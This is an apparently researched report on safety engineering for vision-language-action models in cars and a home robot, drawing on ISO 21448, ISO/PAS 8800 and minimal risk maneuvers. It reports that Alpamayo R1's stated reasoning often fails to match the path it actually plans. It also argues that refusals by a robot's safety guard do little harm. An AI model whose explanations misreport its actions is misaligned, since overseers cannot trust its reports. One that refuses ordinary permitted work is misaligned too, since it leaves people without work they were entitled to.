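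The intervals make this conclusion look much weaker. They come from a bootstrap, which resamples the clips 10,000 times and recalculates the threshold each time. The threshold reached 70 in 97.5 percent of these samples for right turns and 86.6 percent for passing, but in only 58.0 percent for intersections and 56.2 percent for stop signals. The figure for right turns rests on 40 clips in which the error actually decreased under noise, which the authors attribute to the small sample. Their earlier paper, *Lost in Fog*, limited its analysis by category to those with at least 100 clips, which excluded right turns. That leaves passing as the only maneuver with fairly good evidence of a higher threshold, and its interval starts at 30.

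The pooled limit is also sensitive to small changes in error. On the 1,558 classified clips, the average error at σ = 70 is 2.214 meters, just over the budget of 2.209 meters. If the error had been five millimeters smaller, the pooled threshold would have been 70 instead of 50, and a single limit would have looked too loose for lane keeping and following rather than too strict for the others.

The paper reports that the gap persists with budgets of 10 and 20 percent, but this is hard to reconcile with its average errors. A 20 percent budget would allow an average error of 2.40 meters, and the error at σ = 70 is 2.30 meters. The pooled threshold would therefore be 70, the highest value tested, so no maneuver could have a higher threshold.

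### Precision and complexity

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that how soon the model fails depends more on the precision a maneuver demands than on how complicated the scene is. A traffic light has high contrast and remains visible through heavy noise, and the model only has to recognize it to decide whether to stop. To nudge around a parked car, the model has to locate the lane boundary to within centimeters, and noise blurs this kind of detail. Following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of distance, which noise also degrades. If this is right, engineers can't assume that a model that handles busy intersections will also handle simpler maneuvers.

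The explanation is plausible, but its best example has only seven clips. At σ = 70, the average error in those clips grew by 1.13 meters, and one or two unusual clips could account for much of that increase. The paper describes the result as a pilot finding that needs at least 30 clips.

For the larger categories, the form of the budget may explain part of the pattern. Because the budget is a percentage of the clean error, it allows larger increases for maneuvers with a larger clean error. It allows the error to rise by 0.37 meters at stop signals but by only 0.26 meters when following a vehicle. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the largest increases under any perturbation were 0.36 meters for stop signals and 0.34 for following. If both occurred under the heaviest noise, stop signals passed and following failed even though noise increased the two errors by about the same amount, and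 a fixed allowance in meters would have treated them alike.

### When the stated reasoning changes

The thresholds show when the average error becomes too large, but not how bad individual failures are. To measure this, Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared the model's path under each perturbation with its path on the clean clip. In 66 percent of pairs, the model's explanation stayed the same word for word, and the two paths differed by 4.1 meters on average. In the other 34 percent (5,443 pairs), at least one word changed, and the average difference was 21.8 meters, 5.3 times as large.

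Each of these distances is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 waypoints, so it is much larger than the typical shift at a single waypoint. If every waypoint shifts equally, each moves by an eighth of the total, or about 2.7 meters for a total of 21.8 meters. *Lost in Fog* treats a total above 5 meters as unsafe and describes it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. But a total of 5 meters corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 meters at every waypoint, or about 1.1 meters at the end of the path if the gap widens steadily, and both are less than the width of one lane.

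The extent of the wording change was almost uncorrelated with the size of the deviation (−0.027), and complete rewrites came with the same average deviation as partial edits. The two papers interpret the edits differently. *Lost in Fog* calls mere paraphrases negligible because 98.9 percent of the changed explanations had a different action word or object. The later paper finds that 71 percent of changes kept the same category of action, and it describes the medium-sized edits as paraphrases of the same decision.

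A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the spread of deviations as several overlapping bell curves, grades the failures by severity. A statistical criterion that penalizes each additional curve selected six, giving severity bands with average deviations of 5.3, 16.0, 29.4, 47.2, 76.0 and 124.2 meters. About two thirds of the changed pairs fall into the lowest two bands and about 5 percent into the highest two, which the paper labels high-severity.

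The paper treats the six bands as evidence that the outcomes are discrete, though it doesn't claim that the bands reflect decisions inside the model. A smooth distribution with a long tail could produce similar bands, because one bell curve can't fit a long tail and the procedure keeps adding wider curves further out. From the fourth band on, each average is about 1.6 times the previous one, and the shares keep shrinking. This looks more like a tail than like six kinds of failure. The bands are still useful for separating small deviations from large ones.

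### Two numbers for each scenario

At stop signals, 11.8 percent of the pairs with changed explanations fall into the top two severity bands, compared with 2.9 percent in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute the difference to the kind of decision involved. Errors in lane keeping are mostly small and continuous, whereas at a stop signal the car either stops or drives on, and switching between the two changes the path by a large amount.

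Stop signals and passing both have a noise threshold of 70, so an operational design domain with one number per scenario would make them look equally robust, even though only 3.3 percent of the changed pairs in passing are severe. The paper therefore proposes two entries for each scenario, the noise level at which failure starts and the share of failures that are severe. The threshold would be used to specify the operational design domain and analyze triggering conditions, and the severe share to assess severity. Together they would form an acceptance criterion, but the paper does not specify how large a severe share is tolerable.

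The case for reporting the rate of severe deviations alongside the average is stronger than the case for the thresholds. When the explanation changes, heavy noise and excessive brightness cause similar average deviations (23.3 and 21.0 meters), but 7.5 percent of these cases are severe under noise and 4.9 percent under brightness. An average can't show this difference, and rare large deviations are the most likely to matter for safety.

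Two numbers are probably still too few. The severe share counts only pairs with a changed explanation, so it leaves out how often explanations change. Multiplying the two gives the share of all pairs that are severe:

| Maneuver | Pairs with changed explanation | Severe, of changed pairs | Severe, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 39.3% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Lane keeping | 26.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
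| Following a vehicle | 39.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 36.2% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 27.5% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signals | 24.9% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersections | 35.6% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The paper describes failures at stop signals and intersections as rare but large. But the explanation changes more often at intersections than in lane keeping, so "rare" doesn't fit if a changed explanation counts as a failure. Over all pairs, the results are slightly worse at intersections than at stop signals. The figure for nudging is based on three pairs.

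The two proposed entries also cover different conditions. The threshold covers only noise, while the severe share pools noise, fog and lighting, so a maneuver could fail its noise criterion because of its results in fog. The paper acknowledges that a specification fit for deployment may need an entry for every combination of maneuver and perturbation. It would also need data on how often each perturbation occurs on real roads, because an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 limits the risk in use, not the failure rate in a test that applies every perturbation to every clip.

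### Deviations and danger

The model planned a path for each recorded clip, but no car drove those paths. The figures therefore include no collisions, and the model had no chance to correct a mistake a moment later. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the severe share a proxy for real severity.

A large deviation need not be a mistake. With darkened images, 51.7 percent of the paths differed from the clean path by more than 5 meters in total, but the average error against the human driver rose by only 0.05 meters. Many of the new paths must therefore have been about as close to the human's as the old ones, or closer. A model that sensibly stopped in dense fog instead of driving on could also fall in the top deviation band.

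Some of the deviation may come from Alpamayo R1's partly random word selection rather than from the perturbation. The experiments used a fixed random seed, so identical images give identical results, but a tiny change in the image can still switch the output from one acceptable plan to another. Noise at σ = 10 changed 18.1 percent of the explanations and added only 0.01 meters to the average error. Running the clean clips again with other seeds would show how much the paths vary without any perturbation.

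There is also reason to doubt the model's explanations. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models, including Alpamayo R1. When Alpamayo R1 gave a move to the left or right in its explanation, its path went that way in only 59 of 121 scenes. The team also rewrote the explanations to state a different decision and had the model plan again. This changed the paths about 15 percent as much as blanking out the cameras did. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor with additional reinforcement learning, responded somewhat more to such edits but followed its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes.

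This is consistent with the correlation that Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe between changed explanations and changed paths, since whatever disturbs the path may also disturb the text. But it means an engineer can't tell from the new explanation what the car is about to do. Looking inside the model may not help much either. *What Do They See?* (2026) traced how removing an object from the scene affects Alpamayo 1, and found that the component that draws the path can turn almost imperceptible differences in its input into large changes in the path.

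A changed explanation could still serve as an alarm. In *Lost in Fog*, this alarm caught 64.7 percent of the deviations above 5 meters and was falsely raised in 10.2 percent of the other cases. A car in fog has no clean image for comparison, though, and the paper doesn't claim to offer a monitor that works on the road. It suggests comparing explanations from one moment to the next. On the hardware used in the study, the model took 8 to 15 seconds per plan, longer than the 6.4 seconds the plan covers. Delay is also a safety problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines delayed steering as a hazard of language models in cars and concludes that the existing solutions under ISO 21448 and its AI companion, ISO/PAS 8800, are incomplete.

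### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements of production vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, the same preliminary form in which ISO first issued its SOTIF standard, and ISO already lists it as "to be revised". Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI that doesn't have to understand the car's surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), for example, combines it with ISO 26262 alone for software that estimates a battery's charge, whereas a driving VLA would also need ISO 21448.

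Developers start by deriving safety requirements for the AI system. They define the range of inputs it has to handle, restrict the wrong outputs it may produce, and choose metrics and thresholds. They also have to specify the data, check it for safety problems and maintain it over time. At this stage, they should notice if a dataset has only seven examples of nudging around an obstacle. They then test the system and analyze its safety. After release, they collect field data and decide whether to retrain the model and approve it again.

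An annex lists possible technical measures. In ISO's August 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), these include handling inputs unlike the training data and calibrating the model's confidence. Alpamayo R1 could benefit from calibration. In *Lost in Fog*, it asserted that the lane ahead was clear with nearly the same confidence on clean and corrupted images. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes Alpamayo 1.5 in a test of accuracy and calibration under camera corruption.

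ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't define whether a 15 percent rise in error is acceptable. ISO considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements, so developers have to make a safety argument for each project. The hazard analysis has to come from work on the whole vehicle because it is outside the document's scope.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this takes the hardest step for granted. The standard assumes that someone has already translated the tolerable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which the paper says has not been done for Level 3 systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise reports a call for research relating the performance metrics of AI models to the safety of the whole system. The Alpamayo study has the same gap. It measures the model carefully, but nobody has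 worked out how an average error of 2.30 meters instead of 2.00 would change the number of people injured.

### Other work on end-to-end driving

Hazard analysis can also work backward from possible losses. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a control loop and looks for unsafe commands, such as braking that comes too late or not at all. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) apply STPA to a Level 3 highway function with an end-to-end model, drawing on both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. They extend the analysis from driving to development, so that a decision about training data can count as an unsafe action. For instance, if developers leave an important kind of highway merge out of the planned scenes, the training data will be biased.

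This could help explain a weakness that the Alpamayo tests only measure. But Kou and colleagues' case study is an analysis on paper, and the model it examines has separate, jointly trained modules for perception, navigation and planning, which give analysts more to inspect than a typical VLA does.

Experiments in this field seldom use a real car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public research mostly reports benchmark improvements rather than safety guarantees. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, went further by inserting pedestrians and other road users into reconstructions of real scenes and checking whether the model met each requirement for the task, such as yielding at an intersection with stop signs. They used the failure rates to find the conditions where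 the model was weakest, generated more training data for those conditions, and tested again. In ISO 21448 terms, this process moves known hazardous scenarios toward Area 1.

The retrained model then drove a full-scale vehicle without any further training on real roads. It passed safely in 4 of 5 runs of the target scenario, compared with 1 of 5 for the original model. Safe passage is much closer than displacement error to what the standard is about, but five runs per model are very few. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large in favor of the retrained one would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

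## A table-clearing robot analyzed by the same method

A driving model has one job, which its developers know in advance. The following invented example applies ISO 21448 to a robot whose job is less settled. A family owns a wheeled home robot with one arm and a camera on its head, and a VLA turns the camera images and spoken requests into motion. After breakfast, a parent says "clear the table" and leaves the room. The table holds a transparent drinking glass, a freshly boiled kettle and a lit candle. While the robot works, a four-year-old reaches in for the glass.

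### From the instruction to an injury

Under Clause 5, the manufacturer writes down what the robot is for. Suppose the intended function is to carry tableware from a table to the kitchen counter on request, without injuring anyone. The operational design domain is a flat table in a normally lit room, with objects that weigh up to two kilograms. This description doesn't settle whether a kettle or a candle is tableware.

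Under Clause 6, the developers look for behavior of the whole robot that could hurt somebody. It could carry boiling water past a person, move a flame toward a sleeve, or push a glass off the table. It could also do harm by leaving something alone, for example if it nudges the kettle to the edge of the table, within the child's reach, and then turns to the plates. The developers can't dismiss any of these hazards as controllable in general, because nobody can rely on a four-year-old to pull back in time.

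Under Clause 7, they search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind such behavior:

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Resulting motion | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the clear glass | The model misjudges the position of the glass (performance) | The gripper closes beside the glass and pushes it off the table | Cuts |
| Steam in front of the camera | The model loses the outline of the kettle (performance) | The gripper catches the lid and tips the kettle | Scalds |
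| A hand hidden behind the kettle | The model ignores people it cannot currently see (performance) | The arm swings the kettle into the hand | Scalds |
| A request to clear a table with a lit candle on it | Nobody specified what to do with a burning object (specification) | The arm carries the flame past the child | Burns |

In the hidden-hand case, the robot swings the kettle along its usual path, which is the hazardous behavior. The robot's arm hits the child's hand, the lid comes off, and boiling water runs over the child's arm. The loose lid and the absent parent are contributing factors, like the truck that follows too closely.

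Needless braking caused by a misread road sign usually injures nobody, but the robot makes its mistake only when a child's hand is hidden from it, so somebody could be injured every time. The manufacturer therefore can't shorten the test by arguing that most instances of the mistake are harmless.

### What an altered view does to a VLA

So far the table contains only plausible scenarios. Experiments can show whether such conditions disturb a VLA, though almost all of these experiments take place in simulation. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a mug in a microwave. Each model attempted 40 tasks with five random seeds, first undisturbed and then under 22 disturbances at three strengths each. This gave 200 undisturbed and 13,200 disturbed runs per model, or 93,800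 runs in total.

The models completed 79 to 97 percent of the clean runs but only 40 to 63 percent of the disturbed ones. The worst disturbance was an opaque patch over part of the camera image, the nearest equivalent to an object that blocks the view. The next table gives the share of its clean success rate that a model kept, averaged over the three strengths:

| Disturbance | Strongest setting | Average share kept | Range across models |
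|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 40% of the image | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Motion blur | 15 pixels | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Delayed motor commands | 5 steps | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Extra clauses in the instruction | 3 clauses | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |

Changes in light affected π0.5 less. It kept 76.8 percent under altered brightness and under shadows, but only 34.2 percent when the image was out of focus, which is perhaps similar to the effect of steam on a lens.

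Part of the measured loss may have a cause other than the disturbances. One model kept about 68 percent of its success under motion blur, whether the blur was weak or strong. Four models did about as well when the robot lost all readings of its own position as when it lost a tenth of them, and one of them, CogACT, kept only 71 percent of its success on average. A disturbance that reduces success this much at its weakest setting would normally reduce it further at its strongest. The clean and disturbed runs may have differed in some other way, so the ranking of the disturbances is more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

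These runs also involve no people, and each is scored only as a success or a failure. A robot that stops short of the glass gets the same score as one that sweeps it onto the floor. The results therefore support the step from triggering condition to performance insufficiency, but not the step from there to hazardous behavior.

*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to that step by examining how the arm moves in successful runs. In one run, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and placed it on the plate. The benchmark scored this as a success, but dropping a full kettle would have been an accident. When the team changed the camera's viewpoint, π0.5's success rate on one group of ten tasks fell from 98.8 to 69.7 percent. In the runs that still succeeded, the arm's jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) rose by 24.1 percent in the median task,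 and the gripper opened and closed 37.8 percent more. Another VLA, VLANeXt, had nearly the same success rate under this change, 68.0 percent, but its jerk rose by only 3.2 percent and its gripper movement by 2.5 percent. Someone who looked only at success rates would consider the two equally robust and have no reason to prefer VLANeXt, which is less likely to spill.

Higham and colleagues took their disturbances from a benchmark by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, which varies seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, including camera position, lighting and the layout of objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), it contains 10,030 variants. Fei and colleagues tested ten models, among them OpenVLA-OFT with and without its camera on the robot's wrist. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports recent results for a model that also learns to predict how the scene will change:

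| Success rate | Original | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

Some weaknesses have shrunk quickly. When the arm starts from an unfamiliar position, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37.2 percent of runs and ΔWAM in 96.2 percent. Camera and layout changes remain difficult, although the best competitor in the *ΔWAM* comparison scored 14.9 points higher than ΔWAM on camera changes. These scores need caution because *Flex-π* (2026) found that the released LIBERO-Plus code wrongly adds labels, such as camera identifiers, to the robot's instructions in six of the seven categories. Scores produced with that code may therefore reflect a garbled instruction as well as a moved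 camera.

Fei and colleagues also looked for the cause of the layout failures. Several models did almost as well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the target object had moved. The researchers conclude that the models had partly memorized where objects stand. This is a problem for a robot clearing a breakfast table, where the kettle is in a different place every morning.

Evidence from real robots is more limited, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that results from different laboratories are rarely comparable. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested robots under colored light with 25 trials per task, and performance fell most on tasks that depended on identifying particular blocks. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moved the cameras around a real robot during household-style tasks. The main causes of failure included objects at the edge of the image and the robot's own arm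 blocking the view. The arm can therefore block the robot's view of the child's hand, even without a kettle in between.

### Four measures and a test target

The developers now choose measures under Clause 8, here one of each kind.

*System modification.* They add a wrist camera, which sees the glass from close up and from a second angle. In the table above, OpenVLA-OFT did far better with its wrist camera when the main camera had moved. Training can help too. On another set of simulated tasks, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that unfamiliar camera positions lowered π0.5's success rate by 16.00 percentage points, but lowered that of a model built for variable cameras by only 0.81. *TipDex-VTLA* (2026) instead combines touch sensing with a check of how reliable the image is. This could help a robot find a glass in glare, but if the robot touches a person's hand, the contact itself may be the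 accident.

One functional restriction is that the robot may not lift anything hot or burning. The developers enforce it outside the VLA with a thermal camera and a simple program that blocks the gripper if an object is hotter than 45 °C. Experiments suggest that adding "leave the kettle" to the instruction would be unreliable. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original object. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a single distracting clause reduced the success of two of the seven models almost to zero.

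Before it starts, the robot hands over authority by asking an adult to take away the kettle and blow out the candle. Waiting is safer for the robot than for a car, because nothing bad happens if the adult takes five minutes to respond. If the robot detects the heat only after it has lifted the kettle, it needs a fallback, and stopping may not be the right one.

*Addressing misuse.* The parent has left the robot alone with a small child, which is a foreseeable misuse. The robot could refuse to start without an adult nearby, and it could refuse requests from the child, who may well ask it to do something unsafe with the candle. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) that ordinary users may accidentally trigger unsafe behavior with requests the designers never expected.

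The developers then repeat the analysis and find a new triggering condition for the thermal camera. Polished steel gives off little infrared radiation, so a shiny kettle can look much cooler than it is. A temperature sensor in the gripper wouldn't solve this, because kettle handles are designed to stay cool. The developers might require a matte sticker on the kettle, or make the robot leave alone anything that looks like a kettle, whatever its temperature.

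To set a validation target, suppose people would tolerate one scald per million clearings of a table with a hot kettle on it. By the 3/r rule, a direct test would require 3 million clearings without a scald. Ten robots working eight hours a day, at ten minutes per table, would need about 17 years to finish, and the test would have to be run with a child in the room.

Because of the restriction, the developers can count how often the robot lifts a hot kettle, which is easier than counting scalds. Suppose somebody is within reach in one of ten such lifts, the arm hits that person half the time, and one in five of those collisions causes a scald. The acceptable rate of hot-kettle lifts is then a hundred times the acceptable rate of scalds, or once in 10,000 clearings. The target falls to 30,000 clearings without such a lift, which the ten robots can complete in about nine weeks in an empty room.

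This partly answers Sinha and colleagues, who write that testing safety in the real world is unsafe by definition. It doesn't help with the hidden hand if the robot carries something else dangerous, such as a knife. That mistake occurs only when a hand is present, so the developers would need a rubber hand and many more runs.

### Where the method strains

The candle is the most awkward entry in the hazard table because the hazard can arise without any sensor failing. A robot with perfect vision would still have to decide whether "clear the table" includes a burning candle. This is an insufficiency of specification, but part of the specification is the parent's three-word instruction, given after the robot left the factory. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "clean the kitchen", whose user expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia. They consider it infeasible to list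 all such unspoken constraints.

Developers can guard against some hazards without working out what every request means, by specifying what the robot must never do. Limits on temperature, force and speed apply to any task, and developers can test them before release. Such limits work well where a sensor measures the dangerous quantity more or less directly, as with the relief valve on a pressure vessel. They don't stop the robot from serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy. For hazards of that kind, the manufacturer can restrict the robot to a fixed set of tasks, with a list of permitted objects for each. This gives the robot a specified functionality again but makes it less general-purpose.

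The robot's operational design domain is also hard to bound. Li and colleagues suggest defining it for robots by the layout of the workspace, the types of object and how close people may come. The manufacturer could limit the example robot to one registered table and 200 kinds of object, but many household hazards come from combinations of objects. A paper napkin is harmless on its own and a lit candle in a holder nearly so, but the napkin could catch fire if the robot puts them side by side. Two hundred kinds of object form 19,900 pairs, which a team might screen with software, and about 1.3 million groups of three. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that exhaustive specification and testing are infeasible in open-ended settings.

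A robot also has to notice when it has left its domain. A common approach is to check whether the current input resembles the training data, but Sinha and colleagues ask what could count as unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet. Defining the domain by conditions that separate sensors can check, such as nobody being within reach of the arm, is safer. This makes the safety argument much easier, but the robot will have to wait whenever someone is within reach, as will happen during most family breakfasts.

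An end-to-end VLA also has no separate sensing and planning outputs to test under Clause 10. Li and colleagues accept that such models need more testing after development. Developers can partly substitute for the missing tests by disturbing one input at a time, as Chen and colleagues did. They found that UniVLA was weakest when they disturbed the images, and AVA-VLA when they disturbed the robot's sense of its own position. This method can locate a weakness but not explain it. Developers can also give the safety functions their own perception, such as a detector that reports only the position of hands, and test that detector under Clause 10 even though the VLA remains opaque.

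The acceptance criterion is harder to justify because households have no equivalent of traffic statistics. Hospitals count scalds, but hardly anyone counts how often people carry kettles past children, so there is no human rate to compare with. The one-in-a-million figure above is made up, as are the three factors that shortened the test. For contact with the arm, developers can instead use the physical limits that Feng and colleagues describe, which are tabulated in ISO/TS 15066 and don't require an accident rate. A similar limit on the temperature of anything the robot carries would cover the kettle. For most other household hazards, the manufacturer would have to start with a heavily restricted robot and collect the missing statistics under Clause 13 from the first families to use it.

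Finally, the 30,000 clearings are evidence only about the version the developers tested. If they update the model every month, each version will be replaced before its nine-week test ends. Changes to a model can greatly affect its performance. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) varied the size of the components in one VLA design, and success under moved cameras ranged from 0 to 31.8 percent. An ordinary update usually retrains a model without resizing it, so its effect may be smaller, but the developers won't know until they test again.

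New tasks raise the same problem. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) notes that rewording an instruction usually doesn't change the required movement, but changing the task or swapping objects does. Test results for "clear the table" should therefore carry over fairly well to "take the dishes away", but not to "set the table".

A separate safety function helps here too. If the thermal cutoff blocks every attempt to lift something hot, evidence about the cutoff remains useful after the VLA changes. The developers still have to check that the two work together, since a retrained model might approach the kettle from an angle the thermal camera doesn't cover.

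### Adapt, rethink or separate

Li and colleagues report that the panel at the SAE World Congress would keep established methods such as hazard analysis, but that developers would have to extend them to account for training data, probabilistic behavior and performance that drifts over time. They list ISO 21448 among several standards that provide a useful foundation. They also advise companies to start with a defined use rather than the technology, and to choose conventional automation where it works better.

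The breakfast example partly supports the panel. An ordinary hazard analysis found several ways the robot could injure a child at one table, and led to measures a manufacturer could build. But most of the replies to the difficulties above involved making the robot do less. The panel is comfortable with this and expects progress to come from narrow deployments that gradually widen. Its advice may be less useful to a company that markets its robot as able to do anything.

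Sinha and colleagues argue that robotics has treated safety too narrowly by concentrating on collisions and excessive force, and that a generalist robot also creates hazards that depend on context, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Their taxonomy also includes hostile users and behavior that conflicts with people's values. They want developers to build safety in from the start, beginning with the data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they give a model few examples of what can go wrong, and collecting more of those examples may endanger people.

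This is a strong criticism of traditional robot safety but a weaker one of ISO 21448, which the paper does not discuss. The blueberry fits the standard's definition of an insufficiency of specification quite well, but offensive gestures, invasions of privacy and attacks fall outside it. Sinha and colleagues also want to keep some of what carmakers do, including continuous evaluation, and they describe their aim as both a synthesis and a rethinking. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't explain how a manufacturer should decide that a robot is safe enough to sell.

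Kim and colleagues would put the safety functions in separate modules around the model. A monitoring layer estimates risk from the robot's perception, planning and control. An intervention layer then uses a decision gate to reject unsuitable plans and an action gate to alter or block unsafe motor commands. In the kitchen, the decision gate would reject a plan to carry the kettle past the child, and the action gate would stop the arm from hitting a hand that appeared suddenly.

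They reach this design by ruling out the alternatives. Safety training improves a model's typical behavior, but when it fails, nothing else keeps a bad decision from reaching the motors. It is also likely to miss the worst cases, because catastrophic failures rarely appear in real-world datasets. A filter for collisions and forces can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. A language model that evaluates plans may detect the danger, but it can't guarantee that the arm moves safely.

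There are two serious objections. The first, from Sinha and colleagues, is that a guard for a generalist robot may need an equally broad understanding of safety, in which case it could have the same blind spots as the model it guards. This objection is weaker than the second because the guard only has to decide when to refuse, not how to clear a table, and unnecessary refusals do little harm. If it mistakes a cold kettle for a hot one and refuses to let the robot move it, the parent has to carry it instead. The second objection is that a VLA that outputs only movements gives the decision gate no plan to examine, which limits the models that the full design suits.

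The three positions are closer than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues also recommend monitoring during operation, and Sinha and colleagues accept guardrails as a final layer. They differ mainly over how much the safety argument should rely on the learned model, and certification currently favors relying on it little. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies notes that some standards explicitly exclude AI from high-integrity functions. A manufacturer could try to certify a thermal cutoff with no learned parts under such a standard, but not the VLA. The cutoff would deal with the kettle and perhaps the candle, but the safety of the guest with the peanut allergy would still depend on the model.

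## Minimal risk conditions in driving standards and the 2026 UN rules

A home robot that finds out a kettle is hot only after lifting it has to end the task somehow. It can freeze and keep holding boiling water over the table, or it can put the kettle down, which means moving it past whoever is sitting there. Automated cars have the same problem at higher speed, and the car industry has written far more about it. Such a car aims for a state called the minimal risk condition (MRC), and the automated maneuver that takes it there is called the minimal risk maneuver (MRM).

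### What the definitions require

SAE has tightened its definition of a minimal risk condition (MRC) in J3016. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the definition as of mid-2019, when an MRC was any condition to which a user or a driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The 2021 version, which ISO and SAE jointly published as ISO/SAE PAS 22736, narrows this to a "stable, stopped condition". ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the standard for minimal risk maneuvers (ISO 23793-1), uses the newer wording. Under the new definition, a car crawling along the shoulder toward the next exit is still performing the maneuver, though it could arguably have been in an MRC under the old one.

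Despite the word "minimal", both versions only require the stop to reduce the risk. They also don't specify whose limits count. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the *attainable* MRC, which depends on the limits of the driving system, from the *expected* MRC, which depends only on the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a car has working brakes and steering and an empty shoulder beside it, but its developers never enabled it to change lanes during a fallback, its attainable MRC is a stop in the traffic lane and its expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder. J3016 defines the attainable MRC, although people often use the term to mean the expected one. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the J3016 definition with a less capable system. A robot arm that can only freeze would likewise satisfy it by freezing, whatever the arm is holding.

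The J3016 definition also covers only crashes, whereas BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) refers to "a collision or other loss". A car that blocks an ambulance may cause a loss without making a crash more likely. The British wording would suit robots better, since a robot that spills hot oil on a kitchen floor causes a loss without hitting anything.

ISO 21448 makes J3016's concept of a minimal risk condition a design requirement for Levels 4 and 5. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last amended in March 2026, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) summarize the European rules as requiring a maneuver that minimizes risk by bringing the vehicle to a "safe stop". This requirement is stronger than J3016's, and they doubt that vehicles can always meet it.

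### Who performs the fallback

The person who takes over at Level 3 is the *fallback-ready user*. When the driving system requests an intervention, this user either drives on by hand or stops the car, whereas at Levels 4 and 5 the system has to manage the fallback itself. ISO gives examples of events that prevent a system from driving on, and they differ by level:

| Event | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
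|---|---|---|---|
| The driving system or another part of the vehicle fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user does not respond to a request to take over | Yes | No | No |

The second event cannot happen at Level 5 because a Level 5 system by definition has no such limits on where and when it can drive.

The third event overlaps with what J3016 calls a *failure mitigation strategy*, which is a function of the vehicle rather than the driving system. It brings the car to a controlled stop if a Level 3 user fails to respond for a long time, or if a catastrophic failure leaves the driving system unable to control the car. If a Level 3 user falls asleep, either the driving system or the failure mitigation strategy might stop the car. The separation matters more in a catastrophic failure, because a driving system that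 has lost its main computer cannot carry out its own fallback. The same reasoning supports Kim and colleagues' proposal to put a robot's safety functions in modules outside the learned model.

### The maneuver under ISO 23793-1

ISO treats the minimal risk maneuver (MRM) as the driving system's last countermeasure. A car that waits for a downpour to pass, in conditions it can handle, is making a temporary stop, not an MRM. Emergency braking is also separate. It reacts to an obstacle during normal driving and keeps working while the car performs an MRM. An MRM aims for the safest achievable stop, not the quickest, so it normally avoids sudden hard braking. It may break traffic rules, for example by stopping in a lane, if this reduces the risk.

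ISO's example state diagram has two modes for an active driving system, normal operation and minimal risk maneuver (MRM) operation. A triggering event switches the system from normal to MRM operation. Once the car has stopped, it is in the minimal risk condition (MRC), and *standstill management* keeps it there, which on a hill could mean holding the brakes. The diagram's last state is manual driving, and the standard includes a test of whether a person can take over during the maneuver.

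A system that has begun an MRM cannot return to normal operation automatically. If fog triggers the maneuver and lifts four seconds later, the car still stops unless a person takes over. This rule will cause some unnecessary stops, but it also keeps the car from switching back and forth between stopping and driving, which would make it hard for drivers behind to predict.

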